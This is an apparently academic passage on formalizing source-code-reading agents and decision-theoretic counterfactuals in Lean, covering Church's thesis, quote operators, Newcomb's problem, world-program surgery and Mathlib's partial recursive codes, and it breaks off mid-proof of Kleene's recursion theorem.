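Vaishnav's doctoral thesis contains a grammar of Lean's core language. Vaishnav (2026), in *Translating Proofs from Lean to Dedukti*, lists variables, constants, type universes, applications, function abstractions, function types, local definitions and structure projections. None of them returns the code of a function. An author might hope to add the missing operation as an axiom, for example one that measures the length of a player's code:

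```lean
axiom codeLength : (Action → Action) → Nat
axiom length1 : codeLength coopFn1 = 1
axiom length2 : codeLength coopFn2 = 4

theorem contradiction_found : False := by
  have h : codeLength coopFn1 = codeLength coopFn2 :=
    no_inspection codeLength coop_agree
  rw [length1, length2] at h
  omega
```

The two lengths are equal by the lemma, so 1 = 4. Lean can then prove every proposition from these axioms, so a proof that relies on them doesn't show that its theorem is true.

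In Rocq and Agda, without added axioms or special modes, no function F can be proved to give different results for two functions f and g with equal outputs. This holds even though neither system proves function extensionality. If Rocq could prove F f ≠ F g, assuming function extensionality would produce a contradiction, but Forster (2020) notes in *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* that one can assume it consistently. The same limitation applies to Agda because it is based on Martin-Löf type theory, as *When Proofs Meet Programs* explains, and that theory has a set-theoretic model in which functions with equal outputs are equal.

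Unlike Lean, these theories leave the question open. In plain Rocq, a user can add as an axiom either function extensionality or a statement that contradicts it. Church's thesis is the best-known source of such contradicting axioms.

### Church's thesis as an axiom

In constructive mathematics, Church's thesis is the axiom that every function from natural numbers to natural numbers is computable. (The Church–Turing thesis is a different claim, about the informal notion of an algorithm.) To state it, one needs an evaluator with fuel. Let `T c x n` be the result of running the program with code `c` on the input `x` for `n` steps:

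```lean
def ChurchThesis (T : Nat → Nat → Nat → Option Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ f : Nat → Nat, ∃ c, ∀ x, ∃ n, T c x n = some (f x)
```

So every function `f` has a code `c` that gives the right answer on every input if it gets enough fuel. Forster also requires `T` to be monotone in the fuel.

This version states only that a code exists. A stronger version provides a quoting function, `code : (Nat → Nat) → Nat`, which returns a code for each `f`. Type theorists write the two versions with ∃ and Σ, respectively. The difference matters in Rocq because a program generally cannot extract an example from a proof that something exists.

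The strong version contradicts function extensionality. Forster proves this by comparing `code f` with the code of the function that always returns 0. If the codes are equal, `f` always returns 0, since a code computes only one function. Conversely, if `f` always returns 0, function extensionality makes `f` equal to the constant function, so the codes are equal. Comparing the two codes, which are numbers, therefore decides whether `f` always returns 0.

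If a function could read another function's source code, and functions with the same values had the same code, we could solve the halting problem. For each program e, let f(n) be 1 if e halts on its own code within n steps, and 0 otherwise. This function is 0 everywhere exactly when e runs forever on its own code, so comparing f's code with the code of the constant zero function gives a function h that decides whether e halts on its own code. By Church's thesis, some program computes h. We can use that program to build another that halts on its own code exactly when h outputs that it doesn't, which is a contradiction.

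`reify` is also a quoting function, and it coexists with `funext` in Lean. Comparing the programs it returns decides whether two players are equal, but this was already decidable because there are only two forecasts to check. The conflict between quoting and `funext` arises when functions have infinitely many inputs.

The weak version of Church's thesis conflicts with function extensionality only if a choice axiom is available to turn "every function has a code" into a quoting function. In a post on the Agda mailing list, *Classical Mathematics for a Constructive World*, the writer recalls from a book by Troelstra that the three principles together would solve the halting problem. The weak version and function extensionality can both hold without choice, because Swan and Uemura proved that the weak version is consistent with univalence, which implies function extensionality. Forster expects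 that their proof can be adapted to Rocq.

The weak version is of little use for agents. It guarantees that an opponent has a code, but a player needs the code itself to choose an action. If function extensionality also holds, the no-inspection lemma still applies.

In Lean, even the weak claim that every function has a program that computes it is false for any ordinary model of computation. Forster notes that classical logic and a form of countable choice are enough to define a function that no program computes. One such function returns 1 for the codes of programs that halt when given their own code as input, and 0 for all other numbers. An agent in Lean can use this function, and then it has no source code for an opponent to read.

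### A type theory with a quote operator

Pédrot (2024) proved in *Upon This Quote I Will Build My Church Thesis* that the strong version is consistent with Martin-Löf type theory, which had long been an open question. The best earlier result covered a weakened theory without the rule that functions are interchangeable when their bodies are. Pédrot considered that rule too important for reasoning about programs to give up.

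The extended theory adds three operations on functions from numbers to numbers. The first takes a function and returns its code. The second takes a function and an input, and returns the number of steps the code needs on that input. The third returns a proof that running the code on that input for that many steps gives the function's value. Together they provide exactly what the strong version of Church's thesis requires.

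One difficulty was that a function may contain variables whose values are not yet known. The new operations therefore compute only once their arguments contain no free variables.

A second difficulty was that type theory treats terms as interchangeable if they compute to the same result, so terms such as `fun _ => 0 + 0` and `fun _ => 0` must have the same code. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can pick one standard program for each behaviour in a Turing-complete language. Pédrot only needed one for each set of interchangeable terms. In Martin-Löf type theory, every well-typed term has a normal form, the result of simplifying it as far as possible, and terms are interchangeable when their normal forms match. The quote operator therefore returns the code of the normal form, after removing type annotations and some redundant function abstractions.

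In this theory, with C as 0 and D as 1, the first cooperator is `fun _ => 0`. The second does a case analysis on its input and returns 0 in either case. Its normal form still contains the case distinction, which can't reduce to a branch while the input is a variable. The cooperators therefore have different codes, and a player can cooperate with one and defect against the other. Computing both codes proves this in the theory. The difference in codes also refutes function extensionality without using the halting problem, because the cooperators agree on every input, but if they were equal, their codes would be equal too.

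Such a player reads its opponent's normal form rather than the exact source code, so it cannot distinguish two opponents whose texts differ only by a calculation that the theory can carry out in advance, such as 0 + 0. A CliqueBot built on the quote operator would be more tolerant than one that compares texts, but it would still defect against opponents that behave identically to it but have different normal forms.

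Pédrot proved that the extended theory is consistent, that every computation in it ends, and that every closed term of number type computes to a numeral. The proofs are machine-checked in Rocq, but they assume as an axiom that a suitable internal evaluator exists, because writing one in the theory would be routine on paper but extremely laborious to formalize. The base theory is small, with natural numbers, functions, pairs, equality and a single type universe. Adding the same operator to Lean would make it inconsistent, by the argument that ruled out `codeLength`.

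### Metaprograms that read definitions

Lean does have programs that read the source of other Lean definitions. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean first parses a file into syntax trees, then expands macros, and then translates the result into its core language. A metaprogram can take part in this process. It has access to the environment, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as a map from names to declarations, and each definition's body is stored there as a value of the datatype `Expr`. With `import Lean` at the top of the file, a few lines are enough to compare two bodies:

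```lean
open Lean in
def sameText (m n : Name) : CoreM Bool := do
  let a ← getConstInfo m
  let b ← getConstInfo n
  return a.value! == b.value!
```

#eval sameText ``coopFn1 ``coopFn2   -- false
```

This looks like CliqueBot's test, and it distinguishes the cooperators. It doesn't contradict the no-inspection lemma, because its arguments are names, which are data, and `coopFn1` and `coopFn2` have different names. A player that received its opponent as a function would have no name to look up.

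The output `false` is not a theorem either. `sameText` needs an environment, which Lean supplies when it runs the metaprogram. A theorem about `sameText` for all environments would have to cover those where the two names refer to other definitions or to nothing.

Since `Expr` is an inductive datatype like `Prog`, one could copy the two `Expr` values into the file as ordinary data and prove that they are different. But this theorem would be about two pieces of syntax. Connecting it with the behaviour of agents would also require an evaluator, defined in Lean's logic, that maps an `Expr` to the function it describes, which would be a deep embedding of Lean in Lean.

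The diagonal argument behind `missing_behaviour` rules out an evaluator for all of Lean. If `denote c x` is the value at `x` of the numerical function with code `c`, then no code describes `fun n => denote n n + 1`, although Lean accepts its definition. An author therefore has to choose a part of Lean for which an evaluator exists, and it is usually simpler to define a small language like `Prog` instead.

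Metaprograms are still useful for writing proofs. Tactics such as `simp` and `omega` are metaprograms that read the statement to be proved as syntax. In Lean, a tactic produces a term in the core language, and the kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, checks that term. The tactic can inspect how `coopFn1` is written, but the resulting theorem is about the function.

### Comparing memory addresses

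A running program could also try to compare its functions' memory addresses. Lean's *Init.Util* provides `ptrEq`, which tests whether two objects have the same address. Even if one could reason about `ptrEq`, it would be a poor substitute for CliqueBot's test, because two copies of the same text may have different addresses and would then fail the comparison.

Lean marks `ptrEq` as `unsafe` because it can distinguish values that are definitionally equal. An ordinary function gives the same result for such values, and proofs rely on this. The Lean Language Reference states that functions marked `unsafe` are not available to Lean's logic, so no theorem can mention a player that calls `ptrEq` directly.

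The `unsafe` keyword has legitimate uses. The book chapter *Unsafe declarations* gives the example of Aesop, a proof search tool. Its developers wanted a group of datatypes that Lean's rules for inductive types forbid, so they marked the declaration as `unsafe`. Users don't have to trust Aesop, since the kernel checks every proof it finds. Marking the rejected `Agent` structure as `unsafe` would likewise get it past the positivity check. One could then run `contrary` against itself and watch it loop, but could not prove anything about it.

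Some safe functions also use addresses. `withPtrEq` takes two values, a slower equality test, and a proof that the test succeeds whenever the values are equal. When the program runs, `withPtrEq` first compares the values' addresses and skips the slower test if they match. In the logic, it returns the result of the slower test. `withPtrAddr` passes an object's address to a supplied function, but requires a proof that this function returns the same result for every address. In both cases, the address can make the program faster but can't change its answer.

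Lean's `implemented_by` attribute can bypass these restrictions. It tells the compiler to run one function in place of another, and the replacement may be unsafe. Someone could define a player that always defects and attach an implementation that compares addresses and sometimes cooperates. Lean doesn't check that the two agree. Every theorem about the player would be about the definition that always defects, while the compiled program might cooperate.

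## Changing an agent's output inside a world program

Decision theorists compare an agent's options by asking what would happen if the agent chose each one. If the whole situation is a program that calls the agent, one way to answer is surgery, which replaces the agent's output with another action and re-evaluates the rest of the program. This requires finding the places where the program uses the agent's output, which a shallow embedding does not record.

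### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which an agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left the box empty. Her predictions are right 99% of the time.

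| | Prediction: one-box | Prediction: two-box |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In causal decision theory, only the effects of an action count. The predictor has already left, so the opaque box is full with some probability p that the agent can no longer affect. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the agent should take both boxes. In the argument for one-boxing, the prediction varies with the choice, so a one-boxer can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and a two-boxer only 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

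The payoffs are easy to write in Lean:

```lean
inductive Choice where
  | one   -- take only the opaque box
  | two   -- take both boxes

def newcomb : Choice → Choice → Nat   -- choice, then prediction
  | .one, .one => 1000000
  | .one, .two => 0
  | .two, .one => 1001000
  | .two, .two => 1000
```

### Two worlds with the same value

Let the agent `A` be the constant "one-box". In World 1, the predictor runs `A` and uses the result. In World 2, the prediction is "one-box" regardless of the agent, and it happens to be right.

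```lean
def A : Choice := .one

def world1 : Nat := newcomb A A
def world2 : Nat := newcomb A .one

theorem same_value : world1 = world2 := rfl
```

Both worlds are worth 1,000,000. If the author changes the definition of `A` to `.two` and has Lean process the file again, World 1 is worth 1,000 and World 2 is worth 1,001,000. But editing the file happens outside the logic. Inside it, no operation on the worlds' values can produce these two results:

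```lean
theorem no_surgery (S : Nat → Choice → Nat)
    (h1 : S world1 .two = 1000)
    (h2 : S world2 .two = 1001000) : False := by
  rw [same_value, h2] at h1
  exact absurd h1 (by decide)
```

The supposed operation `S` takes a world's value and the new choice. These are 1,000,000 and `.two` in both cases, so `S` has to return the same number for both. Also giving `S` the agent wouldn't help, since both worlds contain the same agent.

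Vladimir Slepnev's post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* models decision problems of this kind with a Python function `world()`, which takes no arguments, calls `agent()` and returns the resulting utility. In his model of Newcomb's problem, which Nesov (2010) discusses in *Controlling Constant Programs*, `world()` calls `agent()` once to fill the opaque box and again to pay out. Nesov points out that the program's code completely determines its output, so the agent seems at first to have nothing to control. Both calls are visible in the Python source, but `world1` is a Lean number and contains no calls.

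The proof of `no_surgery` needs only the rule that equals may replace equals, which holds in all the type theories discussed so far. It doesn't use function extensionality. A quote operator for functions would make no difference, because the two worlds are numbers that compute to the same result.

Function extensionality matters when the agent is a policy, a function from observations to choices. Suppose that a world records the agent's policy and the predictor's model of it, instead of a payoff:

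```lean
theorem same_pair {Obs : Type} (p q : Obs → Choice)
    (h : ∀ o, p o = q o) : (p, p) = (p, q) := by
  rw [funext h]
```

In the pair `(p, p)`, the predictor uses the agent's own policy. In `(p, q)`, she uses a policy that someone else wrote and that always gives the same answer as `p`. Surgery that changes the agent's policy to `r` should turn `(p, p)` into `(r, r)`, but could turn `(p, q)` into `(r, q)`. In Lean the two original pairs are equal, so no function can treat them differently.

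### Why an implication is not a counterfactual

An author might try to avoid surgery and state the counterfactual as an implication: if `A` two-boxes, then World 1 pays 1,000. Lean accepts a proof of this, but it also accepts a proof for every other amount:

```lean
theorem vacuous (x : Nat) : A = .two → world1 = x := by
  intro h
  simp [A] at h
```

The premise `A = .two` unfolds to `Choice.one = Choice.two`, which is provably false in Lean, and a false premise implies anything. The theorem with x = 1,000 is therefore no more informative than the one with x = 7.

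Conditional probabilities have a similar problem. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the probabilities of outcomes given that action, P(outcome and action) / P(action). If an agent is certain to one-box, the formula for two-boxing divides zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of their environment. The result is normally undefined, but Lean defines division by zero as 0, so two-boxing would have an expected payoff of 0 whatever the boxes contained.

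A little uncertainty makes the formula meaningful, but the formula can still favor the worse action. In an example by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses its choice, and the agent then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If the agent nearly always takes the $1, it takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has hit it. Taking the $100 then looks like a loss of $900, so the agent takes the $1.

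Vacuous implications can also mislead an agent that searches for proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant explain, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and a universe program returns the amount taken. The agent knows its own source code and that of the universe program. It spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, the universe returns x, and if I take the 10, it returns y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10.

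Taking the 10 seems inevitable, but consider the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. If the agent finds a proof of it, the agent takes the 5. The universe then returns 5, and the half of the sentence about the 10 is vacuously true. In Lean, for an agent that has taken the 5:

```lean
def taken : Nat := 5
def payout : Nat := taken

example : (taken = 5 → payout = 5) ∧ (taken = 10 → payout = 0) := by
  decide
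```

So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true, and the agent's proof system can verify this. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves the sentence outright. Given enough time, the agent finds this spurious proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that tries short proofs first and accepts any proof about the consequences of its actions. It takes the 10 in this simple universe, where the genuine proof is very short. If the universe does the same thing in a more complicated way, the spurious proof can be shorter.

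*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* adds a rule called playing chicken. The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that the agent won't take some action, and if so, the agent takes that action. A system that proves only true statements about the agent can therefore never prove that the agent will avoid an action. The implications about the actions the agent doesn't take are still vacuously true, but the agent can no longer prove them by refuting their premises.

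### Making the world a function of the policy

The shallow remedy is to make the agent's choice an argument of the world:

```lean
def w1 (a : Choice) : Nat := newcomb a a
def w2 (a : Choice) : Nat := newcomb a .one

example : w1 A = w2 A := rfl
example : w1 .two = 1000 ∧ w2 .two = 1001000 := ⟨rfl, rfl⟩
```

Surgery is now function application. The functions `w1` and `w2` agree at `A` but differ at `.two`, so they are different functions and `no_surgery` doesn't apply to them. An agent that knows `w1` can compare 1,000,000 with 1,000 and one-box. With `w2`, it compares 1,000,000 with 1,001,000 and two-boxes.

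If the agent observes something before choosing, the argument should be its whole policy, as in the `Environment` type. In a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts in the million if she expects the agent to one-box on seeing it. With a perfect predictor, this becomes:

```lean
inductive Seen where
  | full
  | empty

def transparent (p : Seen → Choice) : Nat :=
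  match p .full with
  | .one => newcomb .one .one
  | .two => newcomb (p .empty) .two
```

A policy that one-boxes on seeing the million earns 1,000,000. Under any other policy, the box is empty, and the agent earns 1,000 by two-boxing or 0 by one-boxing. No policy earns 1,001,000, although an agent that sees the full box might think it can get that amount by taking both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an agent should one-box even after seeing the million. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) argues that this kind of reasoning can recommend a disastrous choice. In its example, an agent can take a left box for free or a right box for $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right one. Before the agent observes anything, always taking the left box is an excellent policy,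 since it saves $100 and the box almost never contains a bomb. But the policy also requires an agent who can see the bomb to take the left box and burn to death.

The price of the shallow remedy is that the author has to decide in advance which occurrences of the agent vary. Demski and Garrabrant make this point about decision problems in general: anyone who can consider putting a different agent into a problem has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for it, which is most of the work. The type `Choice → Nat` doesn't help with the division. Lean also accepts a version in which the author forgot to pass the new choice to the prediction:

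```lean
def slip (a : Choice) : Nat := newcomb a A

example : slip = w2 := rfl
```

The definition mentions `A`, but `A` computes to `.one`, so the predictor who runs the agent has become a fixed prediction.

### Surgery on syntax

The remedy that uses a deep embedding is to represent the world as a program and mark its calls to the agent. A small language is enough for Newcomb's problem. Each expression in it is a fixed choice, the opposite of another expression's choice, or a marked call that contains the agent's code.

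```lean
inductive Piece where
  | lit   : Choice → Piece   -- a fixed choice
  | flip  : Piece → Piece    -- the opposite choice
  | agent : Piece → Piece    -- a marked call to the agent

structure WorldProg where
  choice     : Piece
  prediction : Piece

def other : Choice → Choice
  | .one => .two
  | .two => .one

def out : Piece → Choice
  | .lit c   => c
  | .flip p  => other (out p)
  | .agent p => out p

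def value (w : WorldProg) : Nat :=
  newcomb (out w.choice) (out w.prediction)
```

The evaluator `out` ignores the marks and runs the code inside them. The replacement function `cut` goes through a piece recursively and puts the new choice in place of every marked call:

```lean
def cut (c : Choice) : Piece → Piece
  | .lit d   => .lit d
  | .flip p  => .flip (cut c p)
  | .agent _ => .lit c

def surgery (c : Choice) (w : WorldProg) : WorldProg :=
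  ⟨cut c w.choice, cut c w.prediction⟩
```

Here are the two worlds again, with a third in which the predictor has written her own version of the agent. Her program computes "the opposite of two-boxing" instead of "one-box".

```lean
def codeA : Piece := .lit .one

def prog1 : WorldProg := ⟨.agent codeA, .agent codeA⟩
def prog2 : WorldProg := ⟨.agent codeA, .lit .one⟩
def prog3 : WorldProg := ⟨.agent codeA, .flip (.lit .two)⟩

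example : value prog1 = 1000000 ∧ value prog2 = 1000000
    ∧ value prog3 = 1000000 := ⟨rfl, rfl, rfl⟩

example : value (surgery .two prog1) = 1000    := rfl
example : value (surgery .two prog2) = 1001000 := rfl
example : value (surgery .two prog3) = 1001000 := rfl
```

`surgery` can change the agent's output where `S` could not, because it receives programs instead of their values. It also turns any world program into a shallow world. For example, `fun c => value (surgery c prog1)` is the function `w1`. The marks now record the author's decision about what varies. A theorem can refer to these marks or quantify over all world programs.

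World 3 shows the limit of this method. The predictor's program always gives the same answer as the agent's code, but it is unmarked, so surgery does not change it.

Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines surgery for arbitrary Turing machines. An intervention is a computable function that maps a program's code to the code of a new program in which certain variables keep fixed values throughout the run. The new program sets these variables at the start and has extra instructions that prevent later steps from overwriting them.

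Holding a variable fixed from the start can change the outcome even if the variable would have reached that value anyway. In one of Icard's examples, Bea and Cam would each help Alf, but not if the other is already helping. If Alf gets into trouble, both check at the beginning, see nobody there, and go. If the intervention also makes Bea go from the start, Cam sees her and stays at home. In standard theories of counterfactuals, adding a supposition that would have been true anyway can't change what else happens. A world language with changing variables therefore has to specify when a replacement takes effect, as well as where.

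Icard also proved that no algorithm can always decide whether one variable of a program directly influences another. A search through pairs of interventions will eventually find an influence if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none. The function `cut` avoids this problem because it uses marks the author has already placed.

### What should vary with the agent

A rule might place the marks automatically. One candidate replaces every piece whose text is identical to the agent's code, and another replaces every piece that has the same output as the agent. The table gives the value of each world after a change to two-boxing, and the last column gives the values that functional decision theory calls for.

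| | Marked calls | Same text | Same output | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **World 1: predictor runs A** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **World 2: prediction right by coincidence** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| **World 3: predictor's own version of A** | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Comparing texts fails in World 2 because the fixed prediction and the agent's code are both `.lit .one`. Comparing outputs finds the rewritten copy in World 3, but it also changes the fixed prediction in World 2, so in effect it treats the two worlds as the same again.

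The best reason to vary only marked occurrences is that doing so gives a definite result. Once the marks are in place, anyone can compute the counterfactual and check the proof. Causal decision theory corresponds to one way of placing the marks. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a causal intervention cuts the agent's action off from its causes, sets it to a new value, and follows only the effects of the change. In the Lean version, this means marking the agent's own choice and never the prediction, because the predictor acted earlier. With this marking, all three worlds are worth 1,001,000 after the change.

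The objection is that this can describe an impossible situation. In World 1, `A` would two-box while the predictor's run of `A` returns "one-box". Soares and Fallenstein give the example of two identical deterministic agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the situation that `twins` describes. Causal decision theory holds the other agent's action fixed and recommends defecting, although the two agents always act alike and both do better by cooperating. Marking both copies solves this case, but it gives no reason to leave out a copy that is written differently.

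Functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, does include such copies. Under this theory, an agent should ask which output of its decision function would have the best results, and let everything that depends on this output vary with it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators that add 6288 and 1048. Both show 7336 even if they differ in design, and it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different number while the other works correctly and still shows 7336. But if two calculators happen to be pink, the colour of one doesn't depend on the colour of the other. This distinction is the strongest case for letting the prediction vary in World 3 but not in World 2.

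The main objection is that the theory has no general method for telling these cases apart. Yudkowsky and Soares represent the dependencies by a graph and perform surgery on the node for the decision function's output. They take the graph as given, and call deriving it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. A formalization can therefore use the same `surgery` function for functional and causal decision theory, but its author has to place the marks, in different places for each theory.

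World 2 is an extreme case, since a constant agent has the same output as any note that says "one-box". Such coincidences are rarer for agents that respond to many different observations, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs agree on every input. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* suggests a module that searches for proofs of limited length that two pieces of code are structurally similar and give equal results. The limit makes the test computable, but it also affects which pieces of code change along with the agent's output.

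It is also unclear how similar a program has to be to the agent for its output to change too. *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* asks whether supposing that an agent defects changes the actions of only its exact copies and detailed simulations, or of everyone who reasons in a similar way. If it changes everyone's, early humans might have defected against one another and died out, leaving no one to face the problem.

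MacAskill thinks there is often no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. For example, a foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every result where ours has none, and leave it out where ours has one. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign minus sign marks positive numbers, but different algorithms if it means what ours does. In Lean, the evaluator determines what each program outputs, so the question doesn't arise between two pieces of syntax. It does arise when an author has to choose a program to represent a real predictor.

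The predictor may not run anything like the agent's algorithm. In MacAskill's example, the predictor knows that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Functional decision theory would probably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing, even though much of the theory's appeal comes from recommending one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz's more basic worry, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is that if a function returns "one-box", then supposing it returns "two-box" is supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows. The theorem `vacuous` formalizes this argument. Surgery on syntax avoids this problem, because `surgery .two prog1` is another program and the equation that gives its value is true.

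Schwarz similarly suggests supposing instead that one is the kind of agent who chooses differently. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops this idea by letting "the agent's decision algorithm" refer to whichever algorithm the agent has in the imagined situation. Agents could have had other algorithms, so the supposition is no longer impossible. Kocurek adds that this may not be enough for artificial agents that know their own source code and hold that knowledge fixed in every situation they imagine. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* proposes that such an agent instead treat its source code as depending on its policy. If it imagines taking another action, it also imagines having different code, so a proof about its actual code no longer refutes the premise.

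Yudkowsky and Soares considered a version of their theory in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, and concluded that this doesn't avoid the difficulty. The predictor bases her prediction on the function the agent actually uses, so for her to stay accurate in the imagined case, the agent has to imagine that her model of it changes too. In World 3, that model is the unmarked program `.flip (.lit .two)`.

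## Agents as codes for partial recursive functions in Mathlib

Mathlib has a datatype of programs, `Nat.Partrec.Code`, with an evaluator, an encoding into natural numbers and the basic theorems of computability theory, so an author who wants agents to read one another's source code doesn't have to design a programming language. *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (Carneiro, 2018) describes the datatype's design.

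The programs compute the partial recursive functions, which are the functions on natural numbers that a computer with unlimited time and memory can compute. "Partial" means a program may run forever on some inputs. Carneiro preferred these functions to Turing machines because formal proofs about Turing machines require a lot of tedious encoding.

A `Code` can play the Prisoner's Dilemma if it takes the number encoding its opponent as input and outputs 1 to cooperate (C) or 0 to defect (D).

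### Eight constructors

Every program takes a single number as its input. To give a program two numbers, we combine them into one with Mathlib's `Nat.pair`. The pair ⟨a, b⟩ is b² + a if a is less than b, and a² + a + b otherwise, so ⟨2, 3⟩ = 11 and ⟨1, 0⟩ = 2. Every natural number encodes exactly one ordered pair.

Mathlib's documentation page *Gödel Numbering for Partial Recursive Functions* gives the eight constructors and their codes. In the last column, f and g stand for the codes of the smaller programs.

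| Constructor | Output on input n | Code |
|---|---|---|
| `zero` | 0 | 0 |
| `succ` | n + 1 | 1 |
| `left` | the first component of n | 2 |
| `right` | the second component of n | 3 |
| `pair f g` | the pair of f's output and g's output on n | 4⟨f, g⟩ + 4 |
| `prec f g` | a loop with a fixed number of rounds | 4⟨f, g⟩ + 5 |
| `comp f g` | f's output on g's output on n | 4⟨f, g⟩ + 6 |
| `rfind' f` | the result of an unlimited search | 4f + 7 |

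On the input ⟨a, k⟩, `prec f g` starts with f's output on a and runs k rounds, each applying g to a, the round number and the previous result. On the input ⟨a, m⟩, `rfind' f` searches upward from m for the smallest k for which f returns 0 on ⟨a, k⟩, and it is the only constructor that can make a program run forever.

The program `zero` always defects and has code 0. The program `comp succ zero` always cooperates and has code 4 · 2 + 6 = 14. Decoding 14 starts by subtracting 4 and dividing by 4, which gives quotient 2 and remainder 2. The remainder identifies `comp`, and the quotient unpacks into 1 and 0, the codes of `succ` and `zero`. The program `comp succ (comp zero zero)` also always cooperates, but has code 154. The program `rfind' succ` has code 11 and never halts, because no successor is 0.

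Every natural number is the code of exactly one program, so a player never receives an invalid input. In the prime-power scheme used earlier, no program has the code 7. The numbering is still a convention. In Carneiro's paper, `comp` adds 5 and `prec` adds 6, while Mathlib's documentation swaps them, so 14 encodes a different program in each. Some numberings would make the halting problem trivial, such as Carneiro's example of a scheme that gives even numbers to the machines that halt and odd numbers to the others. Mathlib therefore fixes one encoding for each type and requires that a simple program can decode and re-encode.

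### Evaluation with and without fuel

The evaluator has type `Code → Nat →. Nat`, where the dotted arrow stands for partial functions. On each input, it returns a value of type `Part Nat`, which consists of a proposition and a function from proofs of that proposition to numbers. The proposition is true if the program halts on the input. For program 11, the proposition is false on every input.

Returning a `Part Nat` avoids the need for fuel, because the value can be defined without deciding whether the program halts. Lean can check whether an `Option Nat` is `none` or a number, but it can't always check whether a `Part Nat` has a value. Given a proof that the program halts, Lean can compute the output.

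Mathlib also has a version of `eval` with fuel, `evaln`, which returns an `Option`. Any answer `evaln` gives is the answer of `eval` (`evaln_sound`), every answer of `eval` appears with enough fuel (`evaln_complete`), and more fuel never changes an answer (`evaln_mono`).

The fuel `k` in `evaln k c n` limits the input as well as the computation, since `evaln` returns `none` unless n is less than k. Program 14 ignores its input, but it still needs more than 154 units of fuel to cooperate with program 154. Carneiro's definition uses up fuel only when `prec` or `rfind'` repeats the same code, so the fuel is not a step count.

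The limit on inputs has a technical purpose. With k units of fuel, a program answers on at most k inputs, so a finite list can record everything it does. Carneiro used such lists to prove that `evaln` is primitive recursive, meaning that a program without `rfind'` can compute it. A program can then compute `eval` by trying larger and larger amounts of fuel. This makes `eval` itself partial recursive, so a player in this language can run its opponent. (Older Lean files may refer to the theorem about `evaln` as `evaln_prim`. Since May 2025, Mathlib has listed it as `primrec_evaln`.)

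### From functions to codes

Mathlib defines the partial recursive functions separately from the programs, by an inductive predicate `Nat.Partrec` whose rules closely match the eight constructors. A proof that a function is partial recursive therefore has nearly the same shape as a program for it. The theorem `exists_code` connects the two:

```lean
theorem exists_code {f : Nat →. Nat} :
    Nat.Partrec f ↔ ∃ c : Code, c.eval = f
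```

An author can use this theorem to obtain an agent's source code without writing it. The author defines the agent as a Lean function and proves that it is partial recursive, usually by combining library lemmas about its parts. The theorem supplies a program and its adequacy proof. But it states only that such a program exists, so the author can use Lean's choice axiom to name the program but cannot print it.

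The operation `curry` fixes the first of two arguments:

```lean
theorem eval_curry (c : Code) (n x : Nat) :
    (c.curry n).eval x = c.eval (Nat.pair n x)
```

The program `c.curry n` pairs the constant `n` with its input and runs `c` on the pair. The existence of such a program for every `c` and `n` is known in computability theory as the s-m-n theorem. Mathlib's version, `smn`, also states that the program can be computed from `c` and `n`, so programs can use this operation to build other programs.

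Let `e` be a program that returns 1 if the two components of its input are equal, and 0 otherwise. Then `e.curry 14` cooperates with program 14 and defects against every other program. CliqueBot can't be obtained in this way, because no number n is the code of `e.curry n`. The program `e.curry n` contains a program for the constant n, and a program's code is always larger than the codes of its parts, so the code of `e.curry n` is larger than n. CliqueBot therefore has to compute its own code, since it can't contain it as a constant.

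### Kleene's second recursion theorem

Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that a program can do this. Mathlib states it as follows:

```lean
theorem fixed_point₂ {f : Code → Nat →. Nat} (hf : Partrec₂ f) :
    ∃ c : Code, c.eval = f c
```

Here `f` describes a player whose behaviour may depend on a program `c` as well as on the opponent. The hypothesis `Partrec₂ f` means that `f` is partial recursive in both arguments. Under this hypothesis, some program `c` behaves as `f` describes for `c` itself.

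Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that Kleene stated and proved the theorem in two lines of a short paper from 1938. In Mathlib's terms, the proof starts with a program d that does the following on the input ⟨t, x⟩. It treats t as a program, computes the code of `t.curry t`, and returns the value of f for that program on x. Such a program exists by `exists_code`. Now let c be `d.curry d`. Then

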